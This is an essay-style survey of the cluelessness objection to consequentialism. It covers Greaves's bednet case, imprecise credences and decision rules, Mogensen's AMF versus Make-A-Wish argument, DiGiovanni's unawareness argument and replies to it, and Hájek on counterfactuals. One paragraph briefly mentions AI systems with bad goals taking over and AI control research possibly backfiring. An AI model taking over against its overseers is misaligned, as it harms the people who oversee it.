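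That intuition has some support in how the paradox works. The book paradox arises because one partition splits "not red" into nine colours and leaves "red" whole. The dictator stories come in pairs that differ only in which act leads to the dictator. If you split the first story into nine versions, the second splits into the same nine, so the two sides stay equal.

Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic about defending the principle but thinks that practical reasoning, including about selfish choices, can't do without it. Giving it up would therefore mean giving up far more than consequentialism. For example, someone who takes the 8:10 train instead of the 8:25 changes whom they will meet, and perhaps whom they will marry. They can sensibly choose the earlier train for the sake of an extra coffee only if they treat these other effects as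 balancing out.

Mason's model is P. F. Strawson's view of induction, on which learning from experience is part of what it means to be reasonable, and so neither has nor needs further proof. Like the principle of indifference, induction contradicts itself unless it is restricted. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then. If the date is still ahead, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same evidence supports predicting that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and that they will be blue. Philosophers responded by looking for restrictions on induction, and no one stopped learning from experience. Mason's comparison is therefore better than it first looks, since a critic might object that only the principle of indifference contradicts itself. People can't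 do without some form of that principle, but this doesn't show which form is correct or whether it covers a particular choice.

Chappell (2023), in *The cluelessness objection*, tries to avoid the principle. On his view, saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved, and unknown effects can't change that figure until the sceptic shows whether they are good or bad on balance. But this reply may still depend on the principle. The full sum includes a term for everything the child's descendants will do. Leaving that term out has the same effect as setting it to zero, and the obvious reason to set it to zero is that good and bad surprises are equally likely.

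### The dog on the beach

Lenman's other objections would still apply if everyone accepted equal credences. In one of his examples, which Cowen retells, Allied commanders on D-Day have to choose between two French beaches. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but they have no idea which. All they know is that if they land at beach A, a dog will break its leg. If they go by expected value, the military prospects of the two beaches are equal, so they should land at beach B to spare the dog. Lenman finds this hard to accept because he thinks the dog gives them at best an extremely weak reason, given what else is at stake. He thinks every foreseeable benefit gives a consequentialist a similarly weak reason.

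Chappell answers that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the foreseeable effects, not on the size of the unforeseeable ones. Similarly, the MIT notes say that one human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. This seems right. If the commanders could spare the dog without hindering the invasion, they should.

Cowen suspects that the example instead gets its force from what he calls the Principle of Roughness. If you judge Mozart and Beethoven to be roughly equal as composers, discovering one more pretty two-minute piece by Beethoven doesn't oblige you to rank him higher, though discovering fifty more symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would. Similarly, uncertainty about the war might make a dog's broken leg too minor to settle where to land, but if landing at beach A would kill a hundred civilians, the commanders should obviously land at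 beach B. Cowen concludes that consequentialists should give extra weight to big benefits, such as stopping a nuclear bomb in Manhattan or curing children of smallpox.

Burch-Brown objects that larger acts may have correspondingly larger hidden effects. In the random walk, with 10,000 hidden effects of size 1, raising the visible benefit from 1 to 100 lifts the chance of having picked the better future from 50.4% to about 84%. But if the hidden effects are also a hundred times as large, the chance falls back to 50.4%. So a larger visible benefit doesn't by itself make the agent more likely to have picked the better future. If the hidden effects balance in expectation, though, even a small visible benefit gives an act the higher expected value.

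Cowen's stronger point is that complete ignorance about the major consequences is a special case, and that people mostly have at least a slight idea. Suppose the commanders know that beach A would be better in a windstorm, that storms are rare at that time of year, and nothing else of military importance. If the chance of a storm is 1% and landing at A would then save 10,000 soldiers, they should land at A, because the 100 lives saved in expectation outweigh the harm to the dog. People probably do have at least a slight idea about the consequences of invasions. This is less clear for effects a thousand years away, where a slight reason to favor one option often comes with a slight reason to favor the other.

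Lenman also objects that expected value can be zero both when an agent knows that an act will make no difference and when the agent has no idea whether it will do enormous good or enormous harm. It seems wrong to treat these cases alike. Chappell replies that they call for different attitudes, even if they call for the same choice. In the second case, the agent should feel far more anguish and badly want to know more. Expected value can reflect part of this difference. If the right beach is worth M more than the wrong one, commanders who pick at random lose M/2 on average, so reliable information would be worth M/2 to them. If the act makes no difference, information about it is worth nothing.

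### Patterns of action

According to the MIT notes, Lenman thinks that a consequentialist could justify following expected value only by claiming that doing so actually produces the best results, and that nobody can know that it does. One answer in the notes is that expected value might itself be the criterion of rightness, because it better reflects what morality is about. A consequentialist who accepts this answer doesn't need to show that following expected value actually produces the best results.

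Burch-Brown offers something closer to what Lenman asked for. She uses statistical theory to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if no one can be sure that a particular act will. By a pattern she means any regular way of acting, such as following a rule or having a certain character trait.

The random walk gives a rough idea of how this could work. One helpful act with a visible benefit of 1 and 10,000 hidden effects is better overall in 50.4% of cases. Ten thousand such acts have a visible benefit of 10,000. Their hidden effects, if independent, typically add up to about 8,000 in one direction or the other, and the whole series does good on balance in about 84% of cases. For 40,000 acts the figure is 98%. (Independence is doubtful. Once one act has changed everyone who will be born, the next can only change them again, so the hidden effects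 of a whole series may be little larger than those of one act. That would help Burch-Brown.)

Burch-Brown acknowledges that this reasoning works only for events that people can reasonably treat as having an underlying probability distribution. Her examples are dice and the climate, where countless small influences cancel out and leave a stable pattern. But people have long records of dice and weather, and none of what kindness leads to over a thousand years. The calculation also assumes that hidden effects are neither good nor bad on average, which the expected-value reply already had to assume. So Burch-Brown can show that someone entitled to equal credences can expect to do good in fact over many choices, which is a real answer to Lenman's challenge, but she doesn't show that anyone is entitled to those credences.

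### Ignorance and truth

Some philosophers would grant Lenman's claims about ignorance but deny that they refute anything. Chappell imagines someone who must pull a lever to the left or the right, knowing that the fate of the world depends on it but not which way is safe. It would be strange to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. For Chappell, the question of what matters comes before whether people can know how to bring it about. If they can't, that is a sad fact about their situation and no reason to change the theory.

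Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks. Sceptics point out that realists can't rule out being deceived about all of it, but few philosophers conclude from this that realism is false. Dorsey thinks that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles realists.

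The parallel counts against inferring "the theory is false" from "nobody can know which act is right", but it works less well as reassurance. Nobody has positive evidence of being deceived about everything, whereas there is excellent evidence that ordinary acts change who is born, and the random walk suggests that the visibly better act turns out worse about half the time. People also expect a moral theory to guide them, but not a theory about what exists.

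Joe Slater, writing in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026, also considers simply accepting widespread ignorance. He adds that Lenman's argument doesn't apply to "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out massive ramifications, so consequentialists could still make judgments about them. An example might be the last two people on a dying planet, one of whom can relieve the other's pain. Slater doubts that many people will find either response satisfying, but thinks their dissatisfaction may reveal what they demand from a moral theory.

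Accepting ignorance creates a particular problem in step 6. A consequentialist who judges acts by their actual consequences, and admits to knowing almost nothing about them, has to say that nobody knows whether Hitler acted wrongly, which very few people will say. Moving to expected value avoids this problem, so accepting ignorance looks like a last resort for someone who has already lost the argument about indifference.

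### How many choices are symmetrical

The expected-value reply works only if the possible unforeseen effects cancel out exactly in expectation. Greaves herself thinks they don't in complex cases, where the agent has different kinds of reasons to expect systematic long-run effects in opposite directions and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a worse problem than she believes.

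The distinction is hard to apply even when the choice is whether to help an old lady across the road. Moving a hand left or right may well be symmetrical, but helping her and ignoring her are different sorts of act. Helping makes it slightly more likely that she lives another year, that she trusts the next stranger, and that a child who is watching grows up a little kinder. Someone could find weak reasons to think that such effects improve the long run, and perhaps weak reasons to think they worsen it. Even a slight tendency matters when the stakes are large, since raising the chance of saving ten billion lives by one in a billion is worth ten lives in expectation.

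Greaves could answer by classifying individual effects, rather than whole choices, as symmetrical or not. Helping the old lady is still exactly as likely to bring forward one conception as another by a few seconds, so the reshuffling of births that Lenman's argument relies on still cancels out in the expected-value calculation. The faint tendencies do not cancel out, and on this version almost every choice has some.

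## Greaves: evidence about long-run effects that points both ways

The reshuffling of births doesn't trouble Greaves, since the mirror-image stories about it cancel out in expectation. She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. An agent choosing between two acts, A and B, faces it when three conditions hold:

1. The agent has some reasons to expect the unforeseeable effects of A to be systematically and substantially better.
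2. The agent also has some reasons to expect this of B.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

An effect is still unforeseeable, in Greaves's sense, to someone who can explain the reasons on each side at length but can't say which side is stronger.

### The bednet case

Greaves's main example comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money or time its members give. Charity evaluators have often ranked the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes insecticide-treated bednets, among the best places to donate. In lecture slides on the same subject, she supposes that every $3,000 donated saves one child under five. If the child gains about 60 years of healthy life, each year costs about $50, which is very cheap.

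Evaluators base such figures on fairly good data about malaria, but the figures leave out most of what happens afterwards. A child who survives adds one person to the population for some 60 years and may grow up to have children. But parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) describes a divided literature. Many studies find that falling birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find that they offset only some of them. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will make the population smaller. The studies are also hard to combine into one estimate because they use different methods, from comparisons between countries to natural experiments.

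It is even less clear whether a larger population would be good. More people put more strain on land and wildlife, and a British parliamentary group warned in 2007 that population growth was putting development goals out of reach for the poorest countries. But larger populations seem to produce more inventions, and some philosophers think it is good in itself for more people to have lives worth living.

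These two uncertainties multiply. Suppose that each child saved changes the later population by n people, and that each extra person makes a difference of w years of healthy life to the world, apart from the 60 years the child gains. The total effect is then 60 + n × w. With some invented figures:

| Change in population (n) | Effect of each extra person (w) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −40 | −20 |
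| −1 | −40 | +100 |
| +2 | +40 | +140 |

Even a donor who is sure the world has too many people can't tell whether to favour bednets without settling the dispute about birth rates.

Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that if foreign donors pay for front-line health services, governments may do less to provide them, and citizens may stop demanding that they do. In the slides, Greaves adds that the nets may affect a country's wealth and, through it, the risk of human extinction. She is almost certain that the knock-on effects add up to more than 60 years of healthy life gained or lost, but she doesn't know which, perhaps not even in expectation. She claims only that nobody can dismiss the hypothesis that bednets do harm, or be confident of it.

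Greaves thinks the principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments about population aren't symmetrical like the stories about a future dictator. Evidence that crowding destroys habitats is different in kind from evidence that large societies invent more, so we have no reason to give them equal weight.

A donor might say that the arguments are inconclusive and settle on 50%. Greaves replies that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive. A juror who finds the evidence in a murder trial inconclusive doesn't have to be exactly 50% confident that the defendant did it. Even equal credences about the direction of the knock-on effects wouldn't guarantee that they cancel out. If the effects are equally likely to be +500 or −700, their expected value is −100, which outweighs the child's 60 years.

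### Imprecise credences

If no single credence fits the evidence, perhaps a rational agent shouldn't have one. Greaves explores the idea that such an agent has imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. When the evidence doesn't favour some of these functions over others, the agent keeps them all.

A simplified choice makes this easier to follow. Act A brings a sure near-term gain of 10 over act B, and after that it makes an unknown difference of b a year. The evidence allows any b from −0.05 to +0.05 and doesn't say how to weigh the values in between, so the agent's set contains a probability function for each. Over 1,000 years, A's advantage is

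10 + 1,000 × b,

which lies anywhere from −40 to +60. A comes out ahead if b is above −0.01 and behind if b is below it. So a yearly loss a thousandth the size of the sure gain is enough to wipe that gain out, and the evidence can't rule out a loss five times as large.

Choosing A because it is ahead on 60% of the range assumes that equal stretches of the range are equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. The two acts are not tied either. If they were, adding 1 to A's sure gain would make A better, but it only moves the range to −39 to +61, so A is still behind on part of it.

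Maximizing expected value gives no answer when the expected value is a range, so the agent needs another rule. Greaves compares three, each of which agrees with ordinary maximizing when the set contains only one function.

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Verdict on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No single alternative has higher expected value on every function | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative has higher expected value on any function | Neither is permissible |
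| Supervaluational | Determinately so if it is best on every function; determinately not if it is best on none; otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for each |

(One could read the paper's wording of the supervaluational rule as making both acts determinately permissible. The table follows the slides, which fit the conclusion Greaves draws.)

She judges the rules mainly by whether they explain an experience she calls decision discomfort. Many people who feel drawn to effective altruism give little or nothing because they fear their sacrifice might be useless or even harmful. Others hedge by giving much less than they otherwise would.

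On the liberal rule, the agent may do either act and has to pick arbitrarily. Buridan's ass also had to pick arbitrarily, between two identical bales of hay, and most people in its place would take one and feel fine. So having to choose arbitrarily doesn't explain the discomfort.

On the restrictive rule, the agent does wrong whatever it chooses. Moral dilemmas are uncomfortable, but usually because each option involves something terrible, such as killing, and neither donating to AMF nor keeping the money does. And if both options are impermissible and there is no further guidance, the agent, like Buridan's ass, might as well pick one.

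The supervaluational rule is named after a theory of vague language, on which a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. For every value of b except −0.01, where A and B tie, exactly one of the two acts is permissible. A conscientious agent wants to do the permissible act, but under this rule it is indeterminate which one that is. Greaves thinks this comes closest to explaining the discomfort, because "indeterminate" isn't a moral status that the two acts share in the way that "permitted" is. She calls her remarks very preliminary and says only that this is the most promising account she knows of.

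The fact that a rule matches how people feel is fairly weak support for it as a rule about what they should do. In the slides, Greaves also considers explaining the discomfort without imprecise credences. Perhaps the evidence permits many precise credence functions, the agent has to adopt one arbitrarily, and the discomfort comes from knowing how much depends on that choice. Greaves's misgiving is that every choice would then be "ratifiable", meaning that whichever credences the agent adopts, the agent can look back at the resulting act and approve of it.

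### Bednets against Batman

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (The Philosophical Quarterly, 2021) applies the liberal rule to a choice that many effective altruists consider easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to AMF. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. One of them, Miles Scott, spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's helper, "Batkid". In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that AMF could save a young child's life for just under $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks a donor who wants to do the most good should therefore prefer a charity like AMF.

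Mogensen argues that such a donor need not prefer either charity:

1. On any reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible long-term effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so ambiguous that a rational donor's set includes at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does better.
3. A donor should prefer one act to another only if it has higher expected value on every function in the set.
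4. So the donor need not prefer AMF.

Step 3 is the maximality rule, which permits the same acts as Greaves's liberal rule. Much of the support for step 1 comes from extinction risk. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a donation that saves one child does harm overall if it also raises the risk by more than one in 10¹⁶, an amount too small for anyone to measure.

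Huge stakes don't by themselves make credences imprecise, however, so the argument depends mostly on step 2. Mogensen admits that he can't prove this step and appeals to intuition. Proving it is hard partly because nobody has a good general account of how wide a set of credences should be. The set needn't always cover every chance the evidence leaves open. If a coin of unknown bias is drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards black has a partner equally biased towards grey, the chance of grey could be almost anything, yet your credence in grey should be exactly ½. A defender of bednets could hope to find a similar balance in the evidence about the long run, though the arguments about population don't seem to have one.

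Step 3 is also open to dispute, because the maximality rule can permit an act that isn't best on any function in the set. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls "liberal", permits an act only if it is best on at least one function. Suppose that on some function bednets do harm by increasing the population. On that function, a family-planning charity probably does more good than Make-A-Wish. If every function has some charity that beats Make-A-Wish, even if it's a different charity each time, the stricter rule forbids donating to Make-A-Wish. Mogensen replies that suitable alternatives may not exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or have made things worse.

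He also objects to the stricter rule. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, because the first requires the expected number of black balls to be below 30 and the second requires it to be above 30. If it is reasonable to dislike unknown odds in this way, the stricter rule demands too much.

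Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual effective altruist rankings are true, and he doesn't tell anyone to stop giving to AMF. He says only that he can't find a decision theory that supports those rankings, gives due weight to the long term and accounts for how little people know.

### Settling on one credence function

Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational agent always has precise credences, and Greaves accepts that they may be right. On their view, each donor settles on a credence function "by whatever means" and then maximizes expected value as usual. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* starts to do this for bednets by listing the probabilities a donor would need, such as the chance that a change in fertility now meaningfully affects fertility in the long run.

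An agent who expects b to be 0 chooses act A, which it expects to be better than B by 10. Another agent with the same evidence expects b to be −0.02 and chooses B, which it expects to be better by 10. The Bayesian can consistently say that both agents are rational, but then the choice depends on something the evidence didn't settle.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers that a decisive fault. Commenting on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026), which launched an essay competition about his work, he objects that someone who picks one precise credence over many others does so for no reason. A commenter called Arepo answers that every belief ultimately rests on something without a further reason, and that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions. The second point is more useful, but it is hard to extend to long-run effects, because nobody has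 scored a forecast of the effects of bednets over 1,000 years.

The Bayesian can also explain the discomfort. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), Lewis treats complex cluelessness as a matter of fragile credences, which further evidence or thought could easily shift. Suppose an agent thinks b is equally likely to be −0.05 or +0.05. A then has an expected advantage of 10. But if the agent could first find out which value was right, it would choose A for a gain of 60 or B for a gain of 0, an average of 30. The information is worth 20, twice as much as the sure gain. An agent that badly needs information and can't get it has a good reason to feel uneasy, even if its credences are precise. Buridan's ass has no such reason, since it already knows that the bales are equal. This weakens Greaves's case for imprecise credences, because she introduced them partly to explain the unease.

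The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) goes further and argues that credences should be sharp, meaning precise. Mogensen retells Elga's main example, in which someone offers you two bets in quick succession, and you know in advance about both. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it seems irrational to turn both down.

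Let p be your credence in the claim. The first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and the second of 25p − 10. If p is a single number, at least one bet has a positive expected value, because the first does whenever p is below 0.6 and the second does whenever p is above 0.4. But if your credences range from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected value of each bet ranges from −5 to +10. The maximality rule then lets you decline the first bet and, a moment later, the second, so without breaking the rule you can pass up the sure $5 you would get from taking both.

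One response is to give up the idea that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is, and to choose between whole plans instead. Taking both bets is better than taking neither on every function, so the maximality rule forbids the plan of taking neither. You would then have to stick to your plan when the second bet came, even though the rule would let you decline that bet if you applied it to that bet alone.

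Another response is to rank each act by its lowest expected value on any probability function. An agent who does this and thinks ahead takes both bets, because after accepting the first it can guarantee $5 by accepting the second. Mogensen finds this rule far too pessimistic. For example, if the value of act B is known and act A might be worse by 40, the rule picks B even if A might also be better by 6,000.

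Elga's argument is a good reason not to apply the maximality rule to one choice at a time. It is weaker as a defence of donating to AMF, because it doesn't establish which sharp credence to have. People with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 both avoid losing the $5. Similarly, an agent could accept Elga's argument that its estimate of b should be sharp and still not know whether to put it above or below −0.01.

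### Outcomes nobody can list

So far the agent has known what the possibilities are and has lacked only probabilities for them. But an agent may also fail to think of some possibilities, a problem philosophers and economists call unawareness. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, complains that Mogensen leaves out important considerations that nobody has thought of yet, and that this makes his case for imprecision weaker than it could be. Joe Roussos discussed unawareness in a 2021 talk to longtermists, who give priority to improving the far future.

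An agent can know that she is unaware of something without knowing what it is. *Unintended Consequences (2026)* models an agent who suspects that her list of theories about the world is incomplete. She can't add the missing theories and give each a small probability, because she doesn't know which theories are missing.

DiGiovanni makes unawareness the basis of a more sweeping argument than Greaves's or Mogensen's. In his summary of the argument (2026), it has three premises:

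1. To justify preferring A to B for the sake of everyone's good, you must in some sense expect that an idealized version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting that idealized self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.

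He concludes that concern for the good of all never justifies preferring one act to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

He defends premise 3 in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), where he credits Jesse Clifton, another researcher on cluelessness, with key points. One problem is the "catch-all", the possibilities you haven't listed. People notice possibilities that interest them, that their friends talk about, or that make action look worthwhile, so the ones they know about are a biased sample. It is unclear which way the bias runs.

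The other problem is that the possibilities people can name are too vague to assign a value to. For example, DiGiovanni says that campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might prevent atrocities against AI systems, but might also make people too sympathetic to dangerous ones. Dividing the future into finer categories, such as futures in which it is hard to tell whether an AI system has feelings, still doesn't show which effect is larger.

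He also considers research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He estimates that a project in this area changes the probability that such systems take over and colonize space by anything from −0.02 to +0.01. It could lower the probability by working as intended, or raise it by making companies complacent. He says he made these numbers up, but argues that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

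Much of the dispute is about how wide such ranges should be. In a later paper that DiGiovanni quotes, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill deny that any plausible imprecision undermines the case for longtermism. They think no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce the risks of AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. An invented range can't settle this, because it shows only what would follow if the evidence were that poor.

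Some critics say that unknown effects should cancel out in expectation, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered consideration is evidence about the ones still missing, so the unknown effects no longer cancel out. This answer isn't enough by itself, because you can be exactly 50% confident that a coin will land heads while knowing that seeing the result will change your confidence. The answer is stronger once some considerations have been discovered. Altruists have already found many that reversed their earlier views, and it is hard to say what those imply about the rest.

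West, in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), argues instead that when a new argument changes your mind, you often already had the relevant facts but hadn't put them together. On this view, your estimates are interim results of an unfinished calculation, and a new argument continues that calculation. This fits many cases in philosophy, where a new argument brings no new data. But if later steps have often reversed the answer, the view doesn't show that acting on an unfinished calculation is better than guessing.

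EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) gathered many more replies in August. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize with an essay arguing that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow even if imprecise credences are right. His argument uses acts that aren't best on any function, and we can illustrate it by adding a third act, C, to acts A and B. The figures show each option's advantage over B at the two ends of the range, and we can assume they change steadily in between.

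| Option | If b = −0.05 | If b = +0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | +60 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −10 | +5 |
| A with probability 1/5, otherwise B | −8 | +12 |

Neither A nor B is better than C on every function, so the maximality rule permits C. But C is never the best option, and the gamble in the last row beats it at every value of b. The agent is therefore justified in preferring the gamble to C, which contradicts the claim that nobody is ever justified in preferring one act to another. Thornley suggests ruling out acts like C and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one function.

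This refutes the conclusion as DiGiovanni states it, provided that an agent can recognize acts like C in real life. Clifton, one of the judges, doubts that people can do so reliably. Thornley's test also doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because both pass it: each is uniquely best for some values of b. Clifton adds that being best on one function is very weak support for an act that may look terrible on another.

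Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, thinks preferences should come in degrees. He finds it implausible that one dissenting function can turn a clear preference into no preference. One of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. If B counts as exactly 0, A has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 50, so the agent should prefer A to degree 0.2. A score above 1 would mean that A was better on every function.

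Vinding's measure does rank A above B, but it relies heavily on where the range ends. If the evidence allowed b to go as low as −0.07 instead of −0.05, the midpoint would be 0 and the preference would vanish. Clifton raises much the same worry, and thinks the edges of people's sets are hopelessly fuzzy. (The other essay in second place defends setting aside effects about which the agent is clueless.)

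The judges didn't award a further prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a new solution, and they hadn't changed their minds much. This is only weak evidence against the objections, because all three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had helped to develop the case for cluelessness.

### Everyday choices

Greaves ends her paper with a doubt about her own account. Complex cluelessness is everywhere. Governments face it when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools, and individuals face it when choosing a degree or a job, or deciding whether to have children or give up caffeine. In each case there are good reasons of different kinds on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Yet most people use their judgment, accept that the choice is partly arbitrary, and get on with their lives. Greaves thinks that someone who froze at every such decision would have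 something close to a mental illness.

Greaves concludes that donors who feel paralysed may be making the same mistake as someone who can't decide about coffee. Alternatively, her three conditions may not capture what troubles the donors, and a different account is needed.

DiGiovanni answers a similar objection by saying that the difference is one of degree. People choosing a job don't have a complete model of the consequences either, but they understand roughly how jobs affect lives, and they have seen how similar choices turned out, so their decision is less likely to depend on arbitrary guesses about the details. Choices about the good of everyone for all time lack both advantages. This answer is plausible for jobs and caffeine, but less so for wars, where leaders have often been badly wrong about what would follow within a few years.

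People may also be calm about everyday choices for the simpler reason that they don't consider the long-run effects. Someone choosing between two jobs normally thinks about pay, how interesting the work is, colleagues and family over a few decades, not about what each job would do to the world's population or the risk of extinction. Yet taking a job can affect both as surely as donating $3,000 can. If people counted those effects too, they would have as much reason for unease as the donor.

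## Whether perfect foresight would remove the problem

Finnis, Lenman and Greaves all doubt that an agent can pick the act with the best consequences, but only some of their reasons depend on how little people know. To separate these reasons from the others, suppose the agent can consult an oracle that knows everything that would follow from each option.

Perfect foresight would remove Lenman's difficulty. Before deciding whether to spare Angie, Richard the bandit would receive a complete, though very long, account of what all her descendants, including Hitler, would do.

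Perfect foresight would mostly remove Greaves's difficulty too. If God told a donor what the bednets would in fact lead to, the donor would have better evidence, and the old range of expected values would no longer matter. Hájek makes a remark that seems to count against this. He thinks "cluelessness" is the wrong word for Greaves's problem, because if an agent's credences are too imprecise to rank two acts, there is no fact about which has the higher expected value by the agent's own lights. Not even God could say which it is, just as God couldn't say whether Sherlock Holmes had an even number of hairs. But this applies to the credences the donor has before learning what the bednets would lead to.

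Perfect foresight would leave one part of Greaves's bednet case unresolved. Suppose an oracle says that a donation would add exactly two people to the world, with lives just worth living, and change nothing else. Donors who disagree about whether adding such people is good in itself would still disagree. If that question has a correct answer, the donors are ignorant of a moral truth, and we can imagine an oracle that knows moral truths too. If it has no correct answer, this part of the case is closer to Finnis's problem than to Lenman's.

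Perfect foresight would not weaken Finnis's main objection. He points out that someone who commits to scholarship fails to save the lives they could have saved as a doctor. A student might learn from the oracle that she would save 212 patients as a doctor, or settle three old questions about Roman law as an academic. She would then know all the facts, but Finnis would say she still could not calculate which career contains more good, because life and knowledge have no common unit.

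His argument about innumerable alternatives does depend on human limits, although he suggests otherwise. An oracle could search the whole list at once and name the best option, if there is one. (There might not be, as when someone may name any number and receive that many dollars.) The option it names could be strange. Philosophy Now's *The Impossibility of Maximizing Good Consequences* describes a lecturer who could have typed the winning lottery number into an office computer instead of starting a lecture on time. A lecturer who had heard the digits from the oracle could simply type them in, although without foresight the example sounds like a trick.

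### One scale for every good

In the reverse case, the agent is as ignorant as ever, but a single scale measures health, knowledge, friendship and every other good. The scale has to be correct before anyone adopts it. Finnis agrees that people can adopt a system of measures that relates unlike things, so that a page has, say, six times as many square inches as the book has ounces, but he denies that adopting such a system is anything like calculating with one.

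A common scale of value would not solve the problem that Lenman and Greaves raise. Greaves writes the difference between two acts as a single quantity, V(A₁) − V(A₂), which already assumes such a scale. With one, Richard in Lenman's example would know exactly how bad a dictator was, but he would still have no idea that he was about to spare the ancestor of one.

Perfect foresight would remove Finnis's main objection but leave several smaller ones. The argument about innumerable alternatives would still apply to agents with limited time. Consequentialists would also still face his complaint that they have no reason of their own to maximize the total instead of the average. He makes a similar complaint about whose good to count, and notes that Bentham wavered for 60 years over whether to maximize his own happiness or everybody's.

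A consequentialist can choose to count everyone and maximize the total. It is hard for Finnis to object that this starting point is unexplained, because he regards his own basic principles as ultimate and therefore beyond further explanation.

A common scale would do more damage to Finnis's case for absolute prohibitions. He holds that nobody should choose an act that in itself only damages a basic good. He argues that the only reason for such an act would be that its good consequences outweighed the damage, and that this weighing is senseless. He accepts that if consequentialist reasoning were reasonable, it might sometimes be reasonable to kill an innocent person to save hostages. If there were a common scale, he would need a new argument against that killing.

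| Argument | Why the agent has no ranking | With perfect foresight | With one scale for all goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis on incommensurable goods | The values leave it open | Remains | Goes |
| Finnis on innumerable alternatives | The agent can't finish the search | Goes, if some option is best | Remains |
| Lenman | The agent doesn't know the effects | Goes | Remains |
| Greaves | The evidence leaves it open | Goes, apart from disputes about value | Remains |

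There are two reasons to doubt that foresight and a common scale would give an agent everything it needs. One concerns acts that nobody performs, and the other concerns a future that never ends.

### What would have happened at the pub

The foresight test assumed that there is a fact for the oracle to know about what would follow from each option, and Hájek doubts this. Suppose the agent helps the old lady, but going to the pub instead would have led someone to toss a coin. Hájek thinks it absurd to insist that the coin would have landed heads, or to insist that it would have landed tails. If the world contains real chance, the coin might have landed either way, and there is no further fact about which way it would have landed.

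He also treats conception as a matter of chance, with any of many sperm able to fertilize the egg. On this view, there is no truth about which child would have come from the evening at the pub, let alone what that child's great-grandchildren would have done. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, had already argued briefly that if there are no such facts about chance events, a theory that judges acts by what "would in fact" have happened cannot work. An oracle could foresee the whole actual future and still be unable to say whether the agent had chosen the better act.

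Greaves sets chance aside by assuming determinism, on which any sufficiently precise act has exactly one future. Hájek replies that the acts people choose between are not that precise. "Going to the pub" covers arriving 17 milliseconds after 6:03 and 24 seconds as well as arriving 18 milliseconds after. If the earlier arrival would lead to a line of Buddhas and Einsteins and the later one to a line of Hitlers and Stalins, there is no truth about which would have followed from simply going to the pub. A description that specifies the millisecond may pick out a single future, but nobody can decide to arrive in one millisecond and not the next, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. Advice to arrive at the 17th millisecond is therefore useless, unlike the winning digits the oracle reveals, which the lecturer can type.

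Hájek adds that even an exactly specified arrival at the pub fixes only a tiny part of the world, while the laws of nature determine a single future only given the state of the whole world. Greaves could reply that everything else stays as it actually was. Hájek answers that, under determinism, the agent could have gone to the pub only if a law of nature or the whole past had been different, and there are many ways either could have differed.

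The main reply to Hájek, defended by several philosophers, is a view he calls counterfactual plenitude. On this view, for every act that nobody performs, there is one complete history that would have followed. Nobody can know which history that is, so it sounds silly to say that a coin nobody tossed would have landed heads. Defenders compare such statements with predictions. They argue that "This coin will land heads" can be true now if the coin does land heads, even though the toss is chancy, and that "would" is just the past tense of "will".

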